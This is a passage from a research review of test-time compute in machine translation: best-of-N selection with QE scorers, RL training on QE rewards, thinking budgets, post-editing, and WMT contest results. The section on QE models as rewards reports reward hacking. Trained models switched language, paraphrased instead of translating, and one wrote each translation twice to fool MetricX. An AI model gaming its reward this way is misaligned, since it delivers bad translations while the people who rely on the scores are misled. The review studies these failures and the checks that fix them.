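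Larger generators gained less from selection in these experiments, but the gain peaked at about the same d for large and small ones. A small model can therefore gain more from best-of-N, but it can't be optimized further against the scorer before the gain starts to fall. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the position of the peak also depends on how many human comparisons were used to train the scorer.

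The evidence is less complete for QE models. Tan and colleagues' human ratings cover only 1 and 1,024 candidates, so they can't locate a peak in between. The clearest sign of a peak is that the strongest generator scored higher with QUIT's early stopping than with all 512 candidates.

Combining several scorers should delay the peak if their errors differ. If each of K scorers has a correlation of r with quality, and any two have a correlation of c with each other, their average has a correlation with quality of

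r × √(K / (1 + (K − 1) × c))

Combining three scorers with r = 0.4 gives 0.60 if their errors are unrelated, but only 0.44, little better than one scorer alone, if they correlate with each other at 0.75, as COMET and BLEURT do. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that MBR with several metrics agreed better with human judgments than MBR with one. But Tan and Monz's Kaze-MT still placed lower with human annotators than with automatic metrics, even though it combined three QE models.

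### QE models as training rewards

Training a model to score highly on a QE model exposes the QE model's errors more than best-of-N does. Best-of-N can only choose among translations the generator already writes, so a bad translation that the QE model overrates rarely matters if it appears once in 10,000 samples. Reinforcement learning can make the same kind of translation the model's usual output. The 3B model that Tan and colleagues trained on the KIWI-XL score alone did worse on all five English-Chinese metrics than a single answer from the untrained model, and its BLEU fell from 30.4 to 22.9.

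In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, an 8B multilingual model, with MetricX as the reward and no reference translations. The table shows the results with that reward alone and after they added two checks. The BLEU and XCOMET scores are for translation out of seven languages, and output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible XCOMET score.

| Training reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | XCOMET |
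|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, a language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The human references average 62 tokens. With the language check alone, the model stayed in the right language but added material that wasn't in the source. XCOMET still rose, and the problem showed up only in BLEU. The word-matching check pairs source words with words of similar meaning in the translation, so it penalizes both additions and omissions.

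Liu and colleagues also saw models exploit the metric in other ways. Some paraphrased the source without translating it. A 0.5B model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also grade against a reference, which normally follows the translation in its input, so it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that its model raised its reward by writing vague paraphrases or copying source words. To counter this, the reward combined COMET with BLEU.

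The corrected reward also works for selecting translations. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations per sentence from the original model, kept the one with the highest combined score, and fine-tuned the model on the selected translations. This raised average BLEU over all the language pairs from 17.3 to 18.8, compared with 19.5 for reinforcement learning on the same reward. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the reinforcement-learning model's translation in 42 percent of cases and the original model's in 24 percent. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent. They rated the rest as ties.

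## Longer reasoning in translation

A model can also spend extra compute on a single translation by reasoning before it writes, as s1 did with mathematics problems. It produces only one candidate, so no QE model is needed to select one, and any gain has to come from the reasoning.

Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, measured that gain for 12 models. Six are Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 32B parameters and two are Cogito models with 3B and 8B, all of which can answer with or without thinking. Three are DRT models (7B, 8B and 14B), which their developers fine-tuned on literary translation. The last is Grok-3-Mini, a commercial model with only a low and a high effort setting. The test texts include fiction, biomedical abstracts, culturally specific expressions, ambiguous sentences and sentences with prescribed terminology.

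Li and colleagues set limits of 0 to 2,000 thinking tokens and used budget forcing to cut off longer reasoning. Near 95 percent of the limit, their software raised the scores of the newline and the end-of-thinking marker, so the model was more likely to stop by itself.

COMET22, KIWI22 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the translations. Gemini gave each one a score from 0 to 100, once with a human reference translation and once without. No people rated the translations.

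Li and colleagues describe a small gain at about 100 tokens followed by a plateau, but their averages show even less of a gain. With 100 thinking tokens, the reference-based Gemini score changed by less than 0.4 points for Cogito 8B and for every Qwen3 model of 1.7B or larger. Qwen3 0.6B lost 0.7 points and Cogito 3B lost 4.5. The largest gain at any limit was 1.5 points, for Qwen3 4B with 1,000 tokens. On COMET22, the three largest Qwen3 models did slightly worse with a limit of 2,000 tokens than with no thinking.

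The curves are flat at the end partly because the models don't use all the thinking tokens they are allowed. With a limit of 2,000, Qwen3 8B wrote 821 on average, only 80 more than with a limit of 1,000.

Reasoning effort made no reliable difference to Grok-3-Mini either. At high effort, its average Gemini score was 0.064 points lower than at low effort when the judge had the reference translation, and 0.033 points higher when it didn't. High effort raised the score by 0.45 points on sentences with an ambiguous word and lowered it by 0.78 on sentences with an ambiguous structure and no context.

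### Does a small model reach the next size up?

The Qwen3 results allow a direct test, because the six models differ mainly in size. The table uses the Gemini scores with the reference.

| Qwen3 model | No thinking | Best score with thinking | Limit for that score | Next size up, no thinking | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 58.17 | 57.81 | 300 | 74.42 | None |
| 1.7B | 74.42 | 75.75 | 2,000 | 84.91 | 13% |
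| 4B | 84.91 | 86.38 | 1,000 | 89.20 | 34% |
| 8B | 89.20 | 90.00 | 2,000 | 90.90 | 47% |
| 14B | 90.90 | 91.29 | 2,000 | 90.95 | All |

Only the 14B model passes the 32B model's no-thinking score. It does so at thinking limits of 300 tokens and above, but it started just 0.05 points behind. When both models think with the same limit, the 32B model scores higher at every setting.

Whether this saves compute depends on the length of the text. Suppose the small model thinks for K tokens, and the prompt and translation have P and T tokens. The two models use equal compute when

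K = (M − 1)(P + T)

The 32B model uses 2.29 times as much compute per token as the 14B model (M = 2.29). When the prompt and translation total 100 tokens, the 14B model can therefore generate 129 thinking tokens before it matches the 32B model's compute. With 300 thinking tokens, it would use 1.75 times the larger model's compute. Those 300 tokens fit the budget only when the prompt and translation total more than about 230 tokens. Without thinking, the 14B model uses 44 percent of the 32B model's compute and gets practically the same score.

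The smaller models do much worse in this comparison. On the 100-token sentence, Qwen3 8B with 821 thinking tokens uses about five times the compute of a direct answer from the 14B model but scores 0.9 points lower on average.

Li and colleagues also report a second set of averages that is up to 11 points higher for the smallest model, probably because it weights the benchmarks differently. In both sets, only the 14B model reaches the score of the next larger model. Most of the larger models score around 90 or above, so the judge may also miss differences that a reader would notice.

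### Forcing one more "wait"

For models that stop before the limit, Li and colleagues tried the "wait" extension from s1 once per translation, which added roughly 90 to 300 thinking tokens.

They compared eight models at two limits on four metrics and report that 55 of the 64 scores fell, though one of the 55 is a tie in the printed digits. The measured harm differs by metric. For the four Qwen3 models from 4B up, all 16 COMET22 and KIWI22 scores fell, some by as much as 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. The Gemini scores for the same models fell nine times and rose seven times, never by more than about 0.3 points. "Wait" clearly didn't help, but the evidence that it damages translations comes mostly from COMET22 and KIWI22, which are closely related.

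### Models tuned for literary translation

The DRT models learned to reason about similes and metaphors from MetaphorTrans, a set of English-Chinese literary sentences. On 2,000 test sentences from the same set, their translations improved as the thinking limit increased. Gemini scored these translations for fluency and style without seeing a reference translation.

| Thinking limit | DRT 7B | DRT 14B |
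|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.08 | 76.88 |
| 200 | 79.63 | 81.02 |
| 300 | 80.52 | 81.62 |
| 500 | 80.81 | 82.16 |
| 2,000 | 80.89 | 82.45 |

The gains end at about 500 tokens because the models stop there on their own. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the models how much reasoning the task needs.

For the same compute, the 7B model can generate two thinking tokens for each one from the 14B model. With 200 tokens for the 7B model and 100 for the 14B, the 7B model scores almost three points higher. With 400 and 200, it scores 0.3 points lower, and the 14B model's score at 200 tokens is higher than the 7B model's best score. The larger model overtakes the smaller one as the budget grows, as in the Pythia and Llemma experiments.

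The small model's win at the lowest budget may mean little, because both models learned to write nearly 500 tokens of reasoning and a limit of 100 cuts them off early. Most of the rise in the table may come only from letting them finish. Li and colleagues don't report DRT scores without thinking, which would show whether the reasoning helps at all. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. When Gemini compared the same translations with the reference, the 7B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.0 and then slipped to 92.7.

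The pattern disappears outside MetaphorTrans. On long literary documents, the DRT 7B model used 1,870 of its 2,000 tokens, but its scores rose and fell without a trend. The scores are noisy because that test has only 43 documents and the other literary test has 187 paragraphs. They rule out a large, steady gain, but not a small one.

### Post-editing

Li and colleagues found a more consistent gain from post-editing, where a model first translates without thinking and then revises the draft. Qwen3 1.7B made its drafts 1.4 points worse when it revised them without thinking. When thinking was allowed but limited to 500 or 1,000 tokens, the models from 1.7B to 14B all improved their drafts, by up to 1.2 points.

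They compare these results with the draft. But a model allowed 1,000 thinking tokens could also have used them to translate the text once. Their results for "wait" include scores for this, apparently averaged in the same way.

| Qwen3 model | Draft without thinking | One translation, limit 1,000 | Draft, then revision, limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 82.33 | 83.65 | 82.93 |
| 4B | 88.70 | 89.78 | 89.89 |
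| 8B | 91.25 | 91.67 | 91.75 |
| 14B | 92.20 | 92.56 | 92.53 |
| 32B | 92.20 | 92.60 | 92.50 |

On this measure, post-editing is barely better than thinking before a single translation, and it uses more compute because the model also has to write a draft. But without the reference, the judge scored post-editing 0.2 to 0.3 points higher for the models from 4B up. Revision does not close the gap to the next model size, except again for the 14B model, whose draft had already tied the 32B model's.

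Li and colleagues also tried adding a quality score for the draft to the revision prompt. Half of that score came from the judge that is given the human reference, which a translation service wouldn't have. Even so, the score made little difference once thinking was enabled.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, ran a simpler test on much larger models. They had the models translate WMT24++, an extended version of the 2024 contest texts, from English into nine languages with reasoning on and off, and graded the results with XCOMET. They also counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the reasoning, which usually signal that a model is reconsidering.

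| Model | XCOMET, reasoning on | XCOMET, reasoning off | Signs of reconsidering per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A-Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 | 1.56 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 | 0.012 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language, all except Claude translating into Farsi. Claude's average loss was less than half a point, the threshold at which Rajaee and colleagues consider a difference noticeable to people, and the other three models averaged losses above it. About two-thirds of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from Japanese, Korean and Chinese, where its score dropped by 6.5 to 8.9 points. This suggests a failure specific to those languages more than a general harm from reasoning.

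Their explanation is that the models reason linearly when they translate. In mathematics, a reasoning model tries an approach, checks it and goes back. In translation, the models split the text into pieces, settle on a translation for each and move on. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 translates a passage about US budget deadlines into French. It chooses "le républicain de Louisiane", keeps an English abbreviation, reformats the dates and never revisits these choices.

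The counts only weakly support this explanation. Claude reconsidered least and lost least, while Command-A-Reasoning reconsidered most and still lost a full point. Counting two words is also a crude measure, and developers often show only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning, which may omit those words.

Better reasoning from another model didn't reliably improve translation either. When Rajaee and colleagues inserted Claude's reasoning into DeepSeek-R1 and Command-A-Reasoning, only DeepSeek-R1's translations improved.

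### Training a model to revise

Rajaee and colleagues then tried to teach a model to make the missing revisions. They had Command-A-Translate, a strong translation model, produce a draft translation of each document, a version revised for accuracy, a version revised for fluency and a final translation. Out of 320,000 documents, only 28,000 had translations that improved noticeably after the draft, and the researchers turned these into reasoning examples. Each example contains the whole draft but repeats only the sentences that a revision had clearly improved, which keeps the reasoning short.

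They fine-tuned Command-A-Reasoning, a 111B model, on these examples. To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the translations, they also trained versions on the same final translations with either different reasoning or no reasoning.

| Version of Command-A-Reasoning | XCOMET |
|---|---|
| Original, reasoning on | 77.3 |
| Original, reasoning off | 78.3 |
| Trained on the final translations, no reasoning | 81.5 |
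| Trained with ordinary reasoning from Command-A-Reasoning or DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6 |
| Trained with the structured reasoning | 82.0 |

The structured version scores 4.7 points higher than the original. Training on good translations accounts for 4.2 of those points, and the reasoning adds the other 0.5, which is right at the threshold for a noticeable difference. The reasoning also roughly doubles the output, because the model writes at least two full translations, a draft and a final one. Rajaee and colleagues selected the examples with MetricX and graded with XCOMET, and Pombal and colleagues found that selecting with one such metric can inflate scores on another.

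In a second test, they paired the structured reasoning with weaker translations. With translations from Command-A-Reasoning, the trained model scored 79.1 using the structured reasoning and 78.1 using Command-A-Reasoning's own reasoning. So the structure helps more when the training translations are poor, but the quality of those translations matters most. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) had concluded that training on synthetic reasoning does no better than training on source texts and translations alone. The two results are only half a point apart.

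Reasoning seems to help more when it brings in information that the model lacks. Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, retrieve similar texts that already have translations. They train Qwen3 models to pick out matching fragments from these texts, then use those fragments to translate. This worked better than showing the model the examples in the prompt or having it write a draft.

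*Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) tested whether step-by-step grammatical analyses of each sentence improve translation for languages with little training text. Including reliable analyses in the prompt improved translation substantially. Training models to write the analyses themselves helped much less, because the models learned the format but made many mistakes in the content.

Training can also make reasoning shorter. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) studied legal translation and found that reasoning in the output improved quality but took many more tokens. Reinforcement learning with reasoning switched on cut the tokens by up to 70 percent for Qwen3.5. Training without reasoning and switching it on later saved compute in training, but the extra compute in use soon exceeded the savings. The best trade-offs came from models that reasoned both in training and in use, or in neither. *Translation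 with Thought* (2026) trains models to adapt their reasoning to the difficulty of the text. A translation scholar who read ten examples for the paper found that the reasoning resembled a human translator's early decisions about style and terminology, but showed little control over tone and idiom.

### Asking for the translation again

Some of the gains from multi-step methods need no explicit reasoning. Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please Translate Again*, tested a method that copies how human translators work. The model first researches the text for difficulties such as idioms, then drafts, refines and proofreads a translation. They compared this with asking the model for a translation and then prompting it up to three more times to translate the text again "to make it better".

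They used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight language pairs. The scores are from COMET22.

| Model and text | One pass | Two | Three | Four | Step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, short segments | 83.11 | 84.16 | 84.19 | 84.15 | 84.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini, documents | 81.67 | 83.76 | 84.14 | 84.19 | 83.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short segments | 84.44 | 84.32 | 83.89 | 83.46 | 84.32 |
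| Gemini 2.0 Flash, documents | 83.35 | 84.89 | 84.70 | 84.67 | 84.93 |

For GPT-4o-mini, asking the model to translate again beats the step-by-step method. For Gemini, the two methods score about the same on documents, but asking again takes two translations instead of four steps. The research step changed the first draft's score by only −0.4 to +0.2 points.

Most of the gain comes from the second pass, and it is larger for documents than for short segments. For Gemini, further passes lowered COMET22. On short segments, even the second pass lowered COMET22 slightly but clearly improved MetricX, so whether the revision helped depends on the metric.

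To find out why the research step added so little, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o trace the differences between translations back to the research notes. The notes did change the translations, but translations that got worse followed the notes about as closely as those that got better. They suggest that the notes contain errors as well as useful information, and that both carry over into the translation.

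These experiments don't compare model sizes, but in the same group's Qwen3 tests, a single revision was enough to put the 32B model ahead of everything the 4B model produced. So revision takes little compute and can improve the large model as well as the small one.

### Reasoning systems in the yearly contests

The best evidence for reasoning comes from human ratings. At the 2025 WMT contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs, nearly all the pairs that people rated. Kocmi reports that the organizers left its reasoning on. The model generated 16.4 million output tokens for the test set, compared with 3.5 million for GPT-4.1, which suggests about four thinking tokens for every token of translation. At list prices, the run cost $250.80, compared with $31.70 for GPT-4.1.

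The contest had no version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning, so the result shows that a reasoning model can translate best, but not how much the reasoning contributed. The organizers also switched reasoning off for Qwen3-235B to avoid errors in collecting its output, so its lower rank does not show the effect of reasoning either.

Two differences between the contest and Rajaee and colleagues' test could explain their opposite results. One is the difficulty of the texts. The contest organizers used a model that predicts translation difficulty to pick the hardest news, social media and speech texts, and most systems had to translate whole documents. WMT24++ is easier, and Cohere's *North Small Translate* report from September 2026 calls it mostly solved for the top systems. If a strong model translates most texts well in one pass, as the 28,000 useful examples out of 320,000 suggest, reasoning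 can improve few translations and may make some worse.

The other difference is the grading. Rajaee and colleagues used only XCOMET, which was also part of the automatic ranking in the 2025 contest. That ranking put the 7B system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but people rated it well below the best systems. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol for grading instead. XCOMET may give lower scores to the freer wording of a model that has reasoned about style, although that seems unlikely to explain DeepSeek-R1's drop of nearly nine points in Chinese.

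Reasoning also makes little difference when language models judge translations. For the 2026 contest, Wu and colleagues compared judges with and without reasoning on human-rated translations from 2025. With reasoning, the correlation between GPT-5.4's rankings and the human rankings rose from 20.8 to 22.6 percent for English to Chinese and fell from 30.8 to 29.7 percent for English to Russian. GPT-4o-mini did worse with reasoning on both language pairs. Wu and colleagues chose Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning as their judge.

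The 2026 contest should give firmer evidence on the effect of model size. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system, with no automatic preselection, and that the organizers' own tests of language models would focus on open-weight ones. An unofficial automatic ranking in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) puts large general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom, including the 9B version of Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is a reasoning model.
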